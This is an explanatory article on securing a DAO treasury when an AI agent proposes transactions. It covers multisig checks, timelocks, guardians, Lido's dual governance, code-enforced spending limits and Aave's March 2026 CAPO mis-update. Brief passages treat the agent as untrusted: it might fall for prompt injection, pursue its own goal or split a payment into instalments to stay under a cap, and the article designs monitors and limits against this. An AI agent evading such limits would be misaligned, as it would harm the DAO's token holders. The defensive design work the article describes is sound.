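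A higher threshold protects better against theft but makes it easier to lose access. A 4-of-7 multisig still works after three signers lose their keys, while a 7-of-7 multisig freezes after one signer does. For this reason, SEAL advises against requiring every signer to approve.

Extra signatures help most when the signers check independently. Suppose each of three signers has a 20 per cent chance of missing a false address, and any one of them can stop the payment. If they check independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 per cent (0.2³). If they all read the same falsified web page, that chance could be close to 20 per cent. engn33r and colleagues therefore recommend using different device manufacturers, locations and software, and at least one signer from outside the organisation for high-value multisigs.

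Signers also need to talk to each other, because the contract counts only approvals. If all five signers in the example review the payment independently and those who notice the problem don't tell the others, at least three will approve the false address about 5.8 per cent of the time. Under SEAL's guides, signers should tell the others when they have checked and signed, and a signer who refuses has even more reason to tell them.

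The Ethereum Foundation recommends a dedicated computer that the signer turns on only to verify and sign transactions. Its signers use a separate address for each multisig, rehearse every quarter if they rarely sign, and must be ready to review a request within 48 hours. To lower the risk of attack, they must never reveal that they are signers. In a DAO, such secrecy could leave token holders unable to tell who approved a bad payment, which weakens the argument from accountability. SEAL's compromise is to publish signers' addresses but let signers identify themselves only by organisation.

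Written procedures set out what a signature is supposed to mean. Patka and colleagues require a "how to check" guide for every transaction. SEAL expects signers to pass an assessment before they get signing rights, and its practical test for signers includes verifying a Safe hash. SEAL's *SFC*, a checklist for treasuries, bars people from approving transactions they initiated. An agent that can propose but not sign meets this rule automatically, as long as the signers don't copy the results of their checks from the agent.

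### Checking the 250,000 USDC payment

The signers should first confirm the contractor's address without relying on the agent's message. Wu's *Guide* to large transfers, also from SEAL, recommends that two team members confirm the address through different channels, such as verified email and a phone call. For a payment between $100,000 and $1 million, Wu wants approval from the chief financial officer and a security officer. A DAO without those posts would have to name two people with similar duties.

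The next step is a test payment worth $10 to $100. Wu treats the contractor's confirmation, together with the transaction's hash, as proof that the contractor controls the address. This isn't enough evidence, since anyone can read the hash from the blockchain, and Wintermute confirmed two test payments to an address it couldn't use. Wu's procedure for incoming transfers is better because it also tests sending money back. In the example, the multisig sends 50 USDC with nonce 118, and the contractor returns it from the same address. This requires another round of three signatures from the DAO.

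For the full payment, the signers then check these values:

| Field | Expected value | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Multisig and chain | The DAO's multisig; chain ID 1 | Open the multisig from a saved bookmark, because anyone can create a lookalike that lists the same signers |
| `to` | 0xA0b86991c6218b36c1d19D4a2e9Eb0cE3606eB48 | This is the USDC contract, not the contractor; compare it with the issuer's website |
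| `value` | 0 | The payment sends no ETH |
| `data`, function | a9059cbb | This is `transfer`; 095ea7b3 would be `approve`, which creates a standing approval |
| `data`, recipient | 24 zeros, then the contractor's address | Compare all 40 characters with the confirmed address |
| `data`, amount | 250,000,000,000 (hexadecimal 3a35294400) | Divide by 1,000,000, because USDC has six decimals |
| `operation` | 0 | An ordinary call; 1 would be a delegatecall |
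| Five fee and refund fields | 0, or the zero address | The multisig refunds nobody |
| `nonce` | 119 | The next unused number after the test payment |

Signers should compare the whole address because attackers generate addresses that match the first and last few characters of a real one. They should also avoid copying addresses from the transaction history, where attackers plant these lookalikes. *Token Transfer Runbook*, by Patka, Arone and colleagues, adds a simulation to confirm that the transaction makes the expected transfer and no others. Each signer then compares the recomputed hash with the one shown on the device, signs, and tells the group.

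All the values in the table could be correct for a payment the DAO shouldn't make, such as a transaction with nonce 120 that pays the same invoice again. Somebody has to check the invoice against a list of those already paid.

### When an agent makes too many requests

If three signers each spend ten minutes checking a payment, an agent that makes 40 requests a day would take up 20 hours of their combined time daily. Signers with that workload will be tempted to approve whatever is in the queue. imToken, a wallet maker, also says that a user may be authorising a whole chain of steps that an agent has planned, rather than a single transaction. The signer might read each step separately and still not know what the chain will do.

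Wu answers that checking takes minutes and a mistake can cost millions. This argument is convincing for payment (a), but much less so for a $20 software subscription.

Another answer is to combine payments into batches. BitGo's *Bulk Withdrawal ERC20 Tokens* describes transactions that pay several recipients in the same token. The maximum number of recipients varies by network and is typically around 100. For a batch of 100, signers compare one set of hashes instead of 100, but they still have to verify 100 recipients and amounts. Batching saves more work when the DAO pays the same people every month and has already confirmed their addresses.

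Batching also weakens one of the simplest checks in Safe. A Safe batch uses delegatecall to run a contract called MultiSend, so `operation` is 1, which signers have learned to treat as a warning. They have to make an exception for batches and check that `to` is the genuine MultiSend contract. They also have to decode every call in the batch, because an attacker could hide an extra one among the payments.

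The other common reply is to require more approvals as the value rises. SEAL's checklist includes this, along with a limit on how much any bot or other automated path can move. engn33r and colleagues allow lower approval thresholds for frequent actions that contracts tightly restrict, such as adjusting a rate within narrow bounds. Ledger goes further and would let an agent's action proceed automatically if it meets a policy that people have set on secure hardware, so people would approve only the exceptions.

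Letting small payments execute under a rule that signers approve in advance is a sensible way to reduce the workload, but it means people no longer sign every action. The safety of each small payment then depends on how well the signers wrote the rule. If people review only payments above 10,000 USDC, an agent could pay a false invoice for 250,000 USDC in 25 instalments of 10,000. To prevent this, the rule would also need to limit total spending.

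Value is also a poor guide for actions such as proposal (b), which move no money when they execute. A DAO that sorts requests only by amount would send a routine salary payment to its signers but let the agent replace the lending market's price source without their approval.

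## The case for delay and veto

Supporters of delay expect signers and voters to approve some bad actions. They would publish every approved action and hold it long enough for anyone to inspect it, object to it or withdraw their money. If approvers make a mistake, or even if someone steals their keys, the resulting action does no damage until the wait ends.

A public delay lets anyone catch an error, not just the few signers of a multisig. One alert person is enough, provided that somebody can act on the warning. Borrowers who could lose their collateral have a strong reason to look. If 50 people independently look at an action and each has a 5 per cent chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one does is about 92 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). That chance is much lower if all 50 rely on the same summary, or if each assumes that somebody else has checked.

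Inspecting a payload takes work because people have to decode it first. *What the vote is about*, a guide to a vote at the staking service Lido, breaks the payload into seven calls and links each to the forum request or earlier vote behind it, so readers can compare the two.

### How a timelock works

OpenZeppelin's *Governance* documents a widely used timelock contract, TimelockController. The contract handles operations, each of which is one call or a batch of calls that succeed or fail together. A hash identifies each operation:

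```
operation ID = H(target, value, data, predecessor, salt)
```

For proposal (b), the target is the lending market, the value is zero ETH, and the data is the call that sets the new price source. The predecessor is the ID of another operation that must execute first, or zero if there isn't one. The salt is an arbitrary value that distinguishes identical operations, such as two equal monthly payments. As with a Governor proposal, changing any of these inputs changes the ID, so nobody can alter a scheduled operation.

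Scheduling an operation starts a timer, which can't be shorter than the timelock's minimum delay. When the timer runs out, the operation becomes ready, and executing it makes its calls and marks it as done. Someone with the right role can cancel the operation any time before it's executed, even after it becomes ready. A proposer can schedule a cancelled operation again, but the timer restarts.

| Step | Role required | In the example DAO |
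|---|---|---|
| Schedule an operation | Proposer | The Governor, after a successful vote |
| Cancel it | Canceller | The Governor, and a guardian if the DAO appoints one |
| Execute it | Executor | Any account |
| Change the minimum delay | None; only the timelock can call this function on itself | The voters, through a proposal that waits out the old delay |

The last rule prevents attackers from shortening the delay just before an attack. Only the timelock should hold the admin role, which can grant and remove the other roles. A developer who kept the admin role after setting up the contract could appoint a new proposer without waiting for the delay.

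A ready operation doesn't expire in this contract. If nobody executes (b) for three months, any account can still execute it, whatever the new price source reports by then. The timelock from Compound, a lending protocol, also works with OpenZeppelin's Governor and does have an expired state.

If the DAO sent its 18 million USDC to the Governor instead of the timelock, an ordinary proposal couldn't spend it, because the transfer request would come from the timelock, which would own none of the tokens. The `relay` function can now retrieve such funds, but OpenZeppelin warns that versions before 4.5 couldn't.

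The delay covers only what the timelock controls. If a founder's key can still change a lending market's price source, the founder can do so immediately. A second proposer on the timelock could schedule a treasury payment without a vote, so OpenZeppelin suggests making the Governor the only proposer.

### Guardians who can only cancel

A timelock gives people time to leave, but stopping a bad action requires someone who can cancel it. Another vote would be too slow, because in the example a vote takes at least ten days and (b) waits in the timelock for only two. Attackers with enough votes to pass a malicious proposal could probably also defeat a vote to cancel it. ENS DAO, which runs a naming service for blockchain addresses, gave a similar reason for setting up a separate canceller in 2024.

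A guardian can hold the canceller role without the proposer role. The DAO can also add a guardian to the Governor itself, where normally only the account that submitted a proposal can cancel it, and only before voting starts. OpenZeppelin's guardian extension lets a chosen account cancel any proposal at any stage. If the DAO installs the extension but doesn't appoint a guardian, each proposer can cancel their own proposals at any stage. The example's agent could then withdraw (b) after finding its own mistake, but anyone who gained control of the agent could also cancel one of its proposals after voters had approved it.

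ENS's Security Council has eight members, and its only power is to cancel proposals waiting in the timelock. The timelock's proposer role includes the right to cancel, but it also includes the right to schedule payments. The DAO therefore gave the role to a small contract that can cancel but not schedule, and the council's multisig controls that contract. Before this, as a stopgap, the DAO had delegated 3.8 million of its tokens to a contract that could only vote against proposals.

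ENS's *Security Council* lists grounds on which the first council could cancel a proposal, including malicious intent and voters with a direct financial incentive to harm the DAO. These grounds mainly cover attacks. A DAO that uses AI to write proposals would want its guardian's mandate to cover honest mistakes too, such as a price source with the wrong number of decimals.

### Adding a delay to a multisig

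Payment (a) has no built-in delay because it goes through a multisig. Zodiac Wiki's *Delay Modifier* describes an add-on that delays transactions from a module, a contract that can act for a Safe without fresh signatures from its owners. Gnosis Guild, which develops the add-on, says that transactions execute in order after a cooldown and can be set to expire. The owners can skip a transaction they don't want.

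Zodiac's add-on delays transactions from modules but not those the owners sign in the usual way, so it won't delay payment (a) if three signers approve it. Optimism's *Safer Safes* delays owner-signed transactions but not those from modules, so it won't delay a payment the agent makes through a module. A DAO that allows both routes needs a delay on each.

### Actions that pass unless someone objects

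An ordinary proposal fails if too few people vote, but under optimistic execution an action passes after a set period unless somebody objects. Some designs settle disputes by a full vote and require a deposit from the proposer, which a successful challenger can win. Lido's Easy Track uses optimistic execution for routine payments, which go through unless objections from holders of its voting token, LDO, reach a threshold.

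Letting payments proceed unless people object spares a DAO with low turnout from voting on every routine payment. But low turnout can also mean that nobody is reading the requests, especially if an AI agent submits dozens of them. Spending limits reduce the possible damage. The Lido vote in *What the vote is about* proposed raising one team's Easy Track limit from $250,000 per three months to $5 million per six months. The new limit would allow ten times as much spending per month, and someone who got false payments past the objectors could take 20 times as much before the limit reset.

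The vote put the new, larger limit in one payload with six other calls, including an extension of Lido's emergency powers. Anyone who wanted to delay the new limit would have had to delay the extension too.

### Lido's adjustable delay

Lido accepts ETH, stakes it (locks it up to help run Ethereum in return for a reward) and gives depositors a token, stETH. Holders of a separate token, LDO, vote on changes to the service, but stETH holders have their money at risk. A fixed delay protects stETH holders poorly because they may not be able to withdraw before it ends. All stakers leave Ethereum through a single queue with limited capacity, and Lido's *Dual Governance* notes that large withdrawals can take weeks or months.

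Under Lido's system, stETH holders can lengthen the delay before a proposal executes by depositing their tokens in an escrow contract. LDO votes have three days of main voting and a two-day objection phase, a schedule zuzu_eeka proposed in *Extend On-Chain Voting Duration*. A successful proposal then waits at least three more days, during which stETH holders who oppose it can make these deposits.

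Lido DAO's *LIP-28* sets two thresholds. Once the escrow holds 1 per cent of all stETH, nobody can execute proposals for at least five days, and the delay grows with further deposits to a maximum of 45 days. If it grows in a straight line up to the 10 per cent threshold, the delay in days for a deposited share of *s* per cent is:

```
delay = 5 + 40 × (s − 1) / 9
```

Deposits of 5.5 per cent would thus delay execution by 25 days. At 10 per cent, a "rage quit" begins, and execution stops until all the stETH in escrow is converted to ETH. According to Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance*, the stETH's owners must then wait another 60 to 180 days before they can collect the ETH. This wait probably discourages people from starting a rage quit over a minor disagreement.

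Before a rage quit, stakers can take their tokens back and LDO holders can cancel the disputed proposal. If neither happens and deposits stay below 10 per cent, the delay eventually ends. During the cooldown that follows, anyone can execute pending proposals, even if opposition is still above 1 per cent. The Block's headline, *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power*, is therefore slightly misleading, since stakers can delay a proposal and leave but can't reject it.

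### Delays at four large DAOs

Sky, formerly MakerDAO, issues the stablecoins USDS and DAI. Its timelock is called the GSM Pause Delay. Sky's *Atlas Edit Weekly Cycle Proposal* (2026) proposed increasing the delay from 24 to 48 hours and went to a poll on 27 April. The poll concerned the Atlas, Sky's written rulebook, and could not change the contract by itself. ENS says its timelock is two days, and Arbitrum's wait includes the time its messages take to reach Ethereum.

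| DAO | Wait after a successful vote | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 24 hours before the April 2026 poll, which proposed 48 | Token holders, by cancelling the change |
| ENS | 2 days | Five of eight council members, by cancelling |
| Lido | 3 days, then 1 more; at least 5 to 45 days if enough stETH holders object | stETH holders, by lengthening the wait; LDO holders, by cancelling |
| Arbitrum | At least 18 days | Nine of twelve council members, by upgrading the contracts immediately |

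### When a delay is long enough

A delay protects people only if they can finish responding before it ends:

```
time to notice + time to decide + time to cancel or withdraw < delay
```

Suppose (b) enters its two-day timelock at 6 pm on a Friday. The new source uses eight decimal places where the market expects 18. Confirming this takes two hours, and the DAO's guardian, a multisig with signers in several time zones, needs ten hours to collect its signatures. Somebody therefore has to notice the problem within 36 hours, by 6 am on Sunday.

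If a borrower notices after 20 hours, the guardian can cancel the proposal at hour 32, with 16 hours to spare. If nobody looks until 10 am on Sunday, the guardian won't be ready until 10 pm, and by then any account will have been able to execute the proposal for four hours. The guardian might still be able to cancel it if nobody has executed it, but a DAO shouldn't count on that.

The payload was public for eight days before the two-day timelock began, so a careful reader had ten days to check it. The first eight days help only if the fault was already visible then, and it might not have been, because someone could change the code behind the new price source after voting ends without changing the payload.

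Reviewers can also take longer to notice a problem when there are more actions to check. If an agent adds 40 operations a day to a two-day timelock, about 80 are waiting at any time. A longer delay gives reviewers more time before each one executes, but they still have to read 40 a day.

Withdrawing funds can be slower than cancelling a proposal. If borrowers have taken 80 per cent of a lending market's deposits, depositors can withdraw only the remaining 20 per cent until some borrowers repay. Withdrawal doesn't help with a treasury payment. Token holders can sell their tokens, but the DAO still loses the money unless someone can cancel the payment during the delay.

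Stakers in Lido's system only have to deposit 1 per cent within the first three days to extend the delay, and they can finish withdrawing later. *Dual Governance*, a forum note on the system's settings, reports research finding that three days is enough for stakers to react. Runtime Verification, which reviewed the design, proved results about how long Lido's timelock can last and how much time stakers have to react. It could not calculate how long a rage quit lasts from Lido's contracts alone, because that also depends on how long withdrawals take.

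### Letting protective actions skip the wait

A delay also holds up repairs. If the lending market's existing price source fails, traders could drain the market long before a vote replaces the source. DAOs can avoid this by letting actions that reduce risk execute immediately while delaying those that increase it.

| Immediately | After the delay |
|---|---|
| Stop new borrowing | Allow borrowing again |
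| Lower a borrowing limit | Raise a borrowing limit |
| Remove an agent's permission to spend | Give an agent permission to spend |
| Cancel a queued operation | Schedule a new operation |

A contract can enforce this easily when the difference is only the direction of a change, for example by letting a guardian lower a limit but not raise it. Other exceptions need more judgement. *GSM Pause Delay*, from the old Maker manual, describes how voters could freeze oracle prices without the usual wait. Voters could also unfreeze prices immediately, which doesn't fit the strict rule because prices may be wrong when they start moving again.

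Lido's emergency pause shows how to choose the length of a protective action. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* describes a committee in which three of six members could pause withdrawals for 11 days. *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* explains the figure as twice the time governance needs to react, which is a five-day vote, plus one day. The vote, a three-day delay and a final one-day wait take nine days, so LDO holders would have time to pass a fix before the pause ended. If stakers lengthened the delay during the pause, 11 days might be too short, so five of the six members can extend the pause until a vote ends it.

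But this pause also traps people who want to leave. If it stops withdrawals during a rage quit, the rage quit can't finish, and nobody can execute the proposal that would end the pause. Lido DAO lets a Tiebreaker Committee of outside builders, staking operators and other Ethereum participants break this deadlock. The committee can also act when proposals have been blocked for a very long time, for instance by a large stETH holder who keeps triggering rage quits.

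An asymmetric rule should therefore list particular functions and limits. A rule that covers "anything that reduces risk" is too vague, because stopping withdrawals protects deposits from a thief but also makes the depositors' position worse. It would also be unwise to let an AI agent decide which of its own requests count as protective.

### The objection that guardians have too much power

A guardian who can cancel every proposal can also cancel the one that would replace the guardian. OpenZeppelin calls it very risky to add cancellers besides the Governor, because they can block decisions that voters have approved. Even a guardian who can only cancel proposals could demand changes to each one in return for letting it through.

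Supporters reply that a guardian with narrow powers can do much less harm than the attack it prevents. If ENS's council wrongly cancels a payment, the treasury still has the money and the DAO can vote again, but if it fails to cancel a theft, the money may be gone for good. The argument is convincing for payments but weaker for urgent repairs, where ten more days can be expensive.

Expiry dates address the risk that a guardian won't give up its power. Under ENS's first arrangement, any account could permanently end the council's power after its term, and the council couldn't prevent it. The term ended on 24 July 2026. avsa.eth's *[EP 6.49] [Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* proposed extending the term by two years and adding a function that would let the DAO, but not the council, extend it again. The proposal failed. The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council*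 reports that ENS co-founder Nick Johnson blocked the renewal and later proposed a newly elected council instead.

ENS DAO's token holders elected eight members under stricter rules. The DAO added a binding agreement with each member and a way to remove members who exceed their mandate, and it raised the threshold for a cancellation from four signatures to five. The higher threshold makes a wrongful cancellation less likely but could slow a justified one. The new term runs until 16 July 2028, according to ENS DAO's final proposal.

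Elections make guardians answer to token holders, but guardians are supposed to protect the DAO when the token vote goes wrong. An attacker with enough votes to pass a malicious proposal might also be able to elect friendly guardians. Long terms help because the attacker would have to wait for the next election or persuade the existing guardians.

Outside members are another safeguard. Lido's emergency committee has seven members, three of whom are listed as working on parts of Lido. Four members must sign to block proposals, so at least one signer has to be an outsider. Executing a blocked proposal or switching off dual governance takes five signatures, at least two of them from outsiders.

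A DAO can also remove its guardian in stages. *OIP 166 Activate Governor Timelock*, a proposal at Olympus DAO, describes the guardian as a temporary safeguard and includes a plan to remove its roles as the timelock proves reliable.

Temporary powers can be hard to give up. Lido's emergency committee was due to lose its authority on 20 June 2026. *Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year* proposed another year, partly because AI-assisted tools were finding more flaws in code that auditors had already checked. The proposal included a promise to reassess the need for the committee before the new expiry date. If AI tools keep finding flaws at this rate, supporters of another extension could make the same argument in June 2027.

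## The case for limits enforced by code

Signatures and delays depend on people reading each action, but an agent that makes 40 requests a day gives them more than they can read. Supporters of code-enforced limits would decide in advance what the agent may do and have a contract reject everything else. People would then need to review only the exceptions.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and three American universities, among others, argues that an AI model should be treated as untrusted, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A "reference monitor" between the model and anything the model could damage would check every request against an explicit policy and permit or reject it. The agent would get only the permissions its task needs, no request could bypass the monitor, and nothing the agent read could widen the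 policy.

The main attraction of limits enforced by code is that a transfer over the limit fails whether the agent misread an invoice, fell for a prompt injection or had a goal of its own. Training can make a model harder to trick, but according to the paper, persistent attackers keep getting through, so training shouldn't be the only barrier. Rules are also easier to tighten safely, because if a DAO narrows a permission and changes nothing else, everything the old rule excluded stays excluded.

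A treasury suits this approach better than most places where agents work. According to the paper, it is hard to build a monitor that covers everything agents do, because they usually act through an open-ended mix of websites, programs and command lines. A treasury contract receives every payment as calldata, with a known function and known values. It is still difficult to turn what people want into exact rules, which is the other problem the paper raises. For example, a contract can test whether a payment is below 50,000 USDC, but not whether the contractor did the work.

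### How a contract enforces a limit

A Safe multisig can enforce limits through modules, which are contracts that can execute its transactions without new signatures from the owners. Safe Foundation's *Modules* describes the steps. The owners first enable the module with an ordinary multisig transaction. The agent then calls the module, which checks that the agent is authorized and the request follows its rules. If both checks pass, the module has the Safe execute the transaction.

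The Safe relies entirely on the module for these checks. Safe's *What is a module?* gives the example of a 3-of-5 account whose module lets one administrator's key control the account alone. A faulty module could therefore empty the account, so signers should review a module far more carefully than a single payment.

The simplest limit is an allowance. Safe's *Set up and use spending limits* explains that any address, including a bot's, can receive permission to spend a capped amount of a token. In another Safe guide, an AI agent can spend 10 USDC a day. According to Candide's *How to Enable Spend Permissions with the Allowance Module*, owners can set the reset period to as long as 65,535 minutes, or about 45 days. The allowance limits how much leaves the account but not where it goes, and in Safe's sample code the agent sends the money to itself.

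A list of approved recipients fills this gap. Circle suggests that treasuries use its Address Book module, which blocks transfers from Circle wallets to unlisted addresses. Such a list would stop payment of the forged invoice in the running example, because the signers would never have added the false address. But the agent must not be able to edit the list.

For a Safe, the Zodiac Roles Modifier can combine these limits. Zodiac Wiki's *Zodiac Roles Modifier* describes it as a permissions module that lets a DAO define roles and assign them to any address. Gnosis Guild's *Conditions* explains how the contract decodes the calldata and tests each value in it. A role for the example's agent might look like this:

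```
contract:   USDC
function:   transfer(recipient, amount)
recipient:  EqualTo address 1  Or  EqualTo address 2  Or ...
amount:     WithinAllowance "daily" (50,000 USDC)
```

If the agent tried to call `approve` instead, the transaction would fail because the role doesn't include that function. Another condition, `CallWithinAllowance`, counts calls instead of tokens. The DAO could use it to allow one payment a month to a contractor on a fixed fee, so an agent with no record of the first payment couldn't make a second that month.

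Rules for trading need to limit the price as well as where the proceeds go. Gnosis Guild's worked example lets a role swap WETH, a token version of ETH, for DAI and back in one pool, and requires the proceeds to return to the treasury. The agent can't send the tokens elsewhere, but it could still trade at a terrible price. To prevent that, the DAO would have to add a `WithinRatio` condition, which compares the amount going out with the amount coming in.

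A guard can reject a transaction that already has enough signatures. According to Safe Foundation's *Guards*, it can run checks before and after a transaction executes. A DAO could use the later check to require that the multisig still holds at least 500,000 USDC, whichever function moved the money. An ordinary guard covers only transactions that the owners sign, so the DAO needs a separate module guard, described in Safe's *setModuleGuard*, for anything the agent does through a module. A broken guard can block every transaction and lock the funds.

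### Delegated wallet permissions

Similar limits exist for accounts outside Safe. *ERC-7710*, a draft standard by McPeck, Finlay and colleagues (2024), lets a contract account delegate some of its powers. The agent submits its action to a contract called a delegation manager, which verifies the permission and then calls the account. A companion draft by Isailovic, Rein and colleagues (2024) defines how an app asks a wallet for such a permission. The request can include an expiry time, and the user can revoke the permission earlier.

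MetaMask, a widely used wallet, implements both drafts. Its *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* gives the example of an app that may spend 10 USDC a day for a month, and AI agents can request the same kind of permission. The wallet shows the user the amount, start time and period in readable form, and contracts called caveat enforcers apply the limits. One enforcer, covered in Consensys Diligence's audit *Metamask Delegation Framework April 2025* (2025), records each period's spending in the contract itself. The limits are optional, and MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers* warns that a delegation without any enforcers can do everything the original account can. TokenPocket, another wallet maker, also builds on the companion draft in its wallet for agents, according to its *EIP-7715 Account with permissions*.

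### Limits on chain and limits on a server

A wallet provider can also check a limit on its own server before it signs a transaction. The blockchain then checks only the signature, so anyone who takes over the server or obtains the key can ignore the limit. To find out where a limit is enforced, a DAO can ask whether it would still hold, as an on-chain limit would, if a thief stole the agent's key and sent a transaction straight to the blockchain.

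| Limit | What it restricts | Where the check runs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe's allowance module | Amount of each token per period | Contract |
| Circle's Address Book | Recipients | Contract |
| Zodiac Roles | Functions, recipients, amounts and number of calls | Contract |
| Safe guards | Conditions that code can test before or after a transaction | Contract |
| MetaMask's caveat enforcers | Amount per period, type of action | Contract |
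| Safe's proposer role | Who can add transactions to the signers' queue | Safe's server |
| A provider's signing policy | Whatever the provider supports | The provider's server |

The proposer role can safely depend on a server because the role gives no power to spend, but a spending limit that exists only on a server deserves more suspicion.

The companion draft, *ERC-7715*, specifies how an app requests a permission but leaves enforcement to the wallet, so support for the draft doesn't establish that code enforces the limits. *ERC-7715* acknowledges that users must trust the wallet's developers to enforce permissions correctly.

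Some products combine the two. In a setup described by the wallet provider Dynamic, the account's owner signs a delegation with a key that Dynamic's system manages, and a contract checks the signature on chain. The agent can't exceed its delegation, but whoever controls the owner's key could issue a wider one. Dynamic also supports unrestricted delegations for trusted contexts "such as agent wallets you control". Controlling an agent's wallet doesn't make the agent's decisions reliable, so this advice conflicts with treating the model as untrusted.

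### The most an agent can lose

Limits on payments allow a DAO to calculate its worst direct loss in advance. Suppose the agent can spend up to *C* in each fixed period of length *P*, and people need a time *D* to notice a problem and revoke the permission. Then:

```
loss ≤ C × (⌈D/P⌉ + 1)
```

The brackets mean "round up". The formula adds 1 because the agent may start spending just before the allowance resets. With a cap of 50,000 USDC a day and 36 hours to detect and revoke, *D/P* is 1.5, which rounds up to 2, and the bound is 150,000 USDC.

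An attacker could take 150,000 USDC in a day and a half under a daily cap of 50,000 that resets at midnight. Suppose they gain control of the agent at 11 pm on Monday. They take 50,000 before midnight, 50,000 on Tuesday and 50,000 early on Wednesday, and the signers revoke the permission at 11 am on Wednesday. Multiplying the daily cap by a day and a half gives only 75,000.

The formula assumes that unused allowance disappears at each reset, as it does with MetaMask's periodic permission. In Roles it can build up. Gnosis Guild's *Allowances* describes a setting, `maxRefill`, at which refilling stops. If the balance can grow to *M*, the bound becomes:

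```
loss ≤ M + C × ⌈D/P⌉
```

If the DAO lets a week's unused allowance accumulate, *M* is 350,000 and the bound triples to 450,000 USDC. Setting *M* equal to *C* restores the original formula.

*D* must include both the time it takes to notice a false payment and the time it takes three signers to approve the revocation. The bound therefore depends on the DAO's bookkeeping being good enough to reveal false payments quickly. If nobody notices small false payments for 30 days, the same daily cap allows a loss of 1.55 million USDC, more than three quarters of the multisig's balance.

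Payment (a), at 250,000 USDC, is five times the daily cap, so the contract rejects it even if the invoice is genuine, and the agent has to put it in the signers' queue. If three signers each spend ten minutes on a request, reviewing all 40 of the agent's daily requests takes 20 hours of their combined time. If only two of those requests exceed the agent's limits, reviewing just those two takes one hour.

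### Why the bound fails for parameter changes

The formula works because the contract counts what the DAO could lose. Proposal (b) moves no tokens, so an allowance can't limit it. The damage from the proposal depends on how much people have borrowed against the affected collateral and how quickly traders react. A DAO can limit the size of each change to a setting, but a small change can still cause a large loss.

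Aave, the lending protocol from the Kelp case, relies on such limits. Its risk stewards can change certain market settings without a full vote, and automated "risk agents" can make some changes too. For one price setting, the contract allows an increase of at most 3 per cent every three days. The cap prevents a sudden large increase, and the wait gives people time to object before the next one.

The setting belongs to a safeguard called CAPO. It protects Aave against a false rise in the price of tokens such as wstETH, a version of Lido's stETH that becomes worth more stETH as staking rewards accumulate. CAPO stores a past exchange rate, the "snapshot", and lets the accepted rate grow from there at a fixed speed:

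```
highest accepted rate = snapshot rate
                        + growth per second × (current time − snapshot time)
```

If the market rate is higher than this, Aave uses the lower figure.

### One update on 10 March 2026

On 10 March 2026, a new risk agent run by the firm Chaos Labs made its first update to CAPO. Rekt's *Aave* reports that the update executed one block after submission, with no human review. Chaos Labs says that an algorithm calculated the values and rule-based checks tested them, so the case is more a test of limits on automation in general than of limits on language models.

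Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* explains what went wrong. The stored snapshot was so old that the agent needed to raise the rate by 6.1 per cent, but the contract allowed only 3. The snapshot time had no such limit, and it moved the whole way:

| | Before | Intended | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot rate | 1.1572 | 1.2282 | 1.1919 |
| Age of snapshot | Over a year | 7 days | 7 days |
| Highest accepted rate | Above the market rate | Above the market rate | About 1.1939 |

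The market rate was about 1.2288. Aave's price for wstETH fell by about 2.85 per cent while the market price stayed the same. The drop made some heavily indebted borrowers look insolvent, which let other traders repay those borrowers' debts and take their collateral at a discount.

*wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), by LlamaRisk, another of Aave's risk advisers, counted 47 liquidations affecting 34 accounts within about two minutes. The wrong price lasted for four hours and eight minutes, but correcting it after ten minutes would have saved these borrowers nothing. Shortening *D* enough always reduces the loss in the formula, but here *D* would have had to be a matter of seconds.

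Reports of the cost differ because they measure different things. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) says the accounts lost a combined $26 million. That is roughly the debt that traders repaid on the borrowers' behalf, which the borrowers no longer owe. LlamaRisk puts the borrowers' actual loss at about $1.03 million, of which about $761,000 was extra collateral taken at the false price and $267,000 was liquidation bonuses. Chaos Labs' figure of 499 ETH is almost the same at that day's price.

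Chaos Labs said affected users would receive compensation. Aave had recovered 141.5 ETH through refunds from BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks, and about 13 ETH in its own fees. The DAO's treasury would cover the rest, up to 345 ETH (roughly $710,000), a larger bill than payment (a) in the example, even though the update itself spent nothing.

### What the limit missed

Chaos Labs and LlamaRisk disagree about how avoidable the error was. In later replies, Chaos Labs called it a narrow edge case that arose because nobody had updated the snapshot for over a year. It pointed to thousands of safe updates by its other systems and about two years of reliable operation by CAPO. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) argues that the 3 per cent limit was a fixed, known property of the contract, and that the agent's software should have produced an update consistent with it.

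LlamaRisk has the better argument, even though it was also asking to be a co-signer. The stale snapshot was visible before the agent started, and a good record elsewhere is weak evidence about an agent that failed on its first update. The limit also contributed to the error. Without it, the snapshot rate would have reached 1.2282 and the highest accepted rate would have stayed above the market.

The designers had limited one input, the snapshot rate, but the harm came from the result of combining two inputs. A better rule would test the result and reject any update that sets the highest accepted rate below a genuine market rate. Chaos Labs planned such a check in its own off-chain software and was still discussing further safeguards in the contract. It explained that a permanent ban on such low values wouldn't work because CAPO has to be able to set its limit below a manipulated market price.

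Off-chain checks also depend on whoever runs them. In April, Chaos Labs ended its partnership with Aave over disagreements about risk management, according to *Chaos Labs Ends Partnership with Aave Amidst Risk Management Disagreements* (Miller, 2026). A rule in the contract would have stayed in force after Chaos Labs left.

LlamaRisk recommends asking, before an agent gets any authority, what would happen if it made the most extreme update its limits allow. An agent with the example's spending role could lose up to 150,000 USDC in 36 hours. An agent with a role that let it set the lending market's price source to any address could lose everything in the market. The DAO shouldn't give its agent the second role, and (b) should go to a vote.

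### Splitting a payment to stay under the limit

A daily cap alone would let the agent pay the 250,000 USDC invoice in five instalments. A Roles condition can also limit the total by requiring each payment to fit within two allowances, such as 50,000 USDC a day and 150,000 USDC per 30 days. The agent could then pay at most 150,000 USDC before the longer allowance refilled. If a problem went unnoticed for 30 days, the agent could pay at most 300,000 USDC, including one refill, compared with 1.55 million under the daily cap alone.

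The DAO also has to count every way the agent can spend. MetaMask's *Allowance exceeded* explains that its enforcers track spending separately for each delegation, so five delegations of 50,000 USDC a day allow 250,000 USDC a day in total. Safe's limits apply to each token separately, so an agent with the same cap on two stablecoins can spend twice that cap. Roles avoids part of this problem because several permissions can share one allowance.

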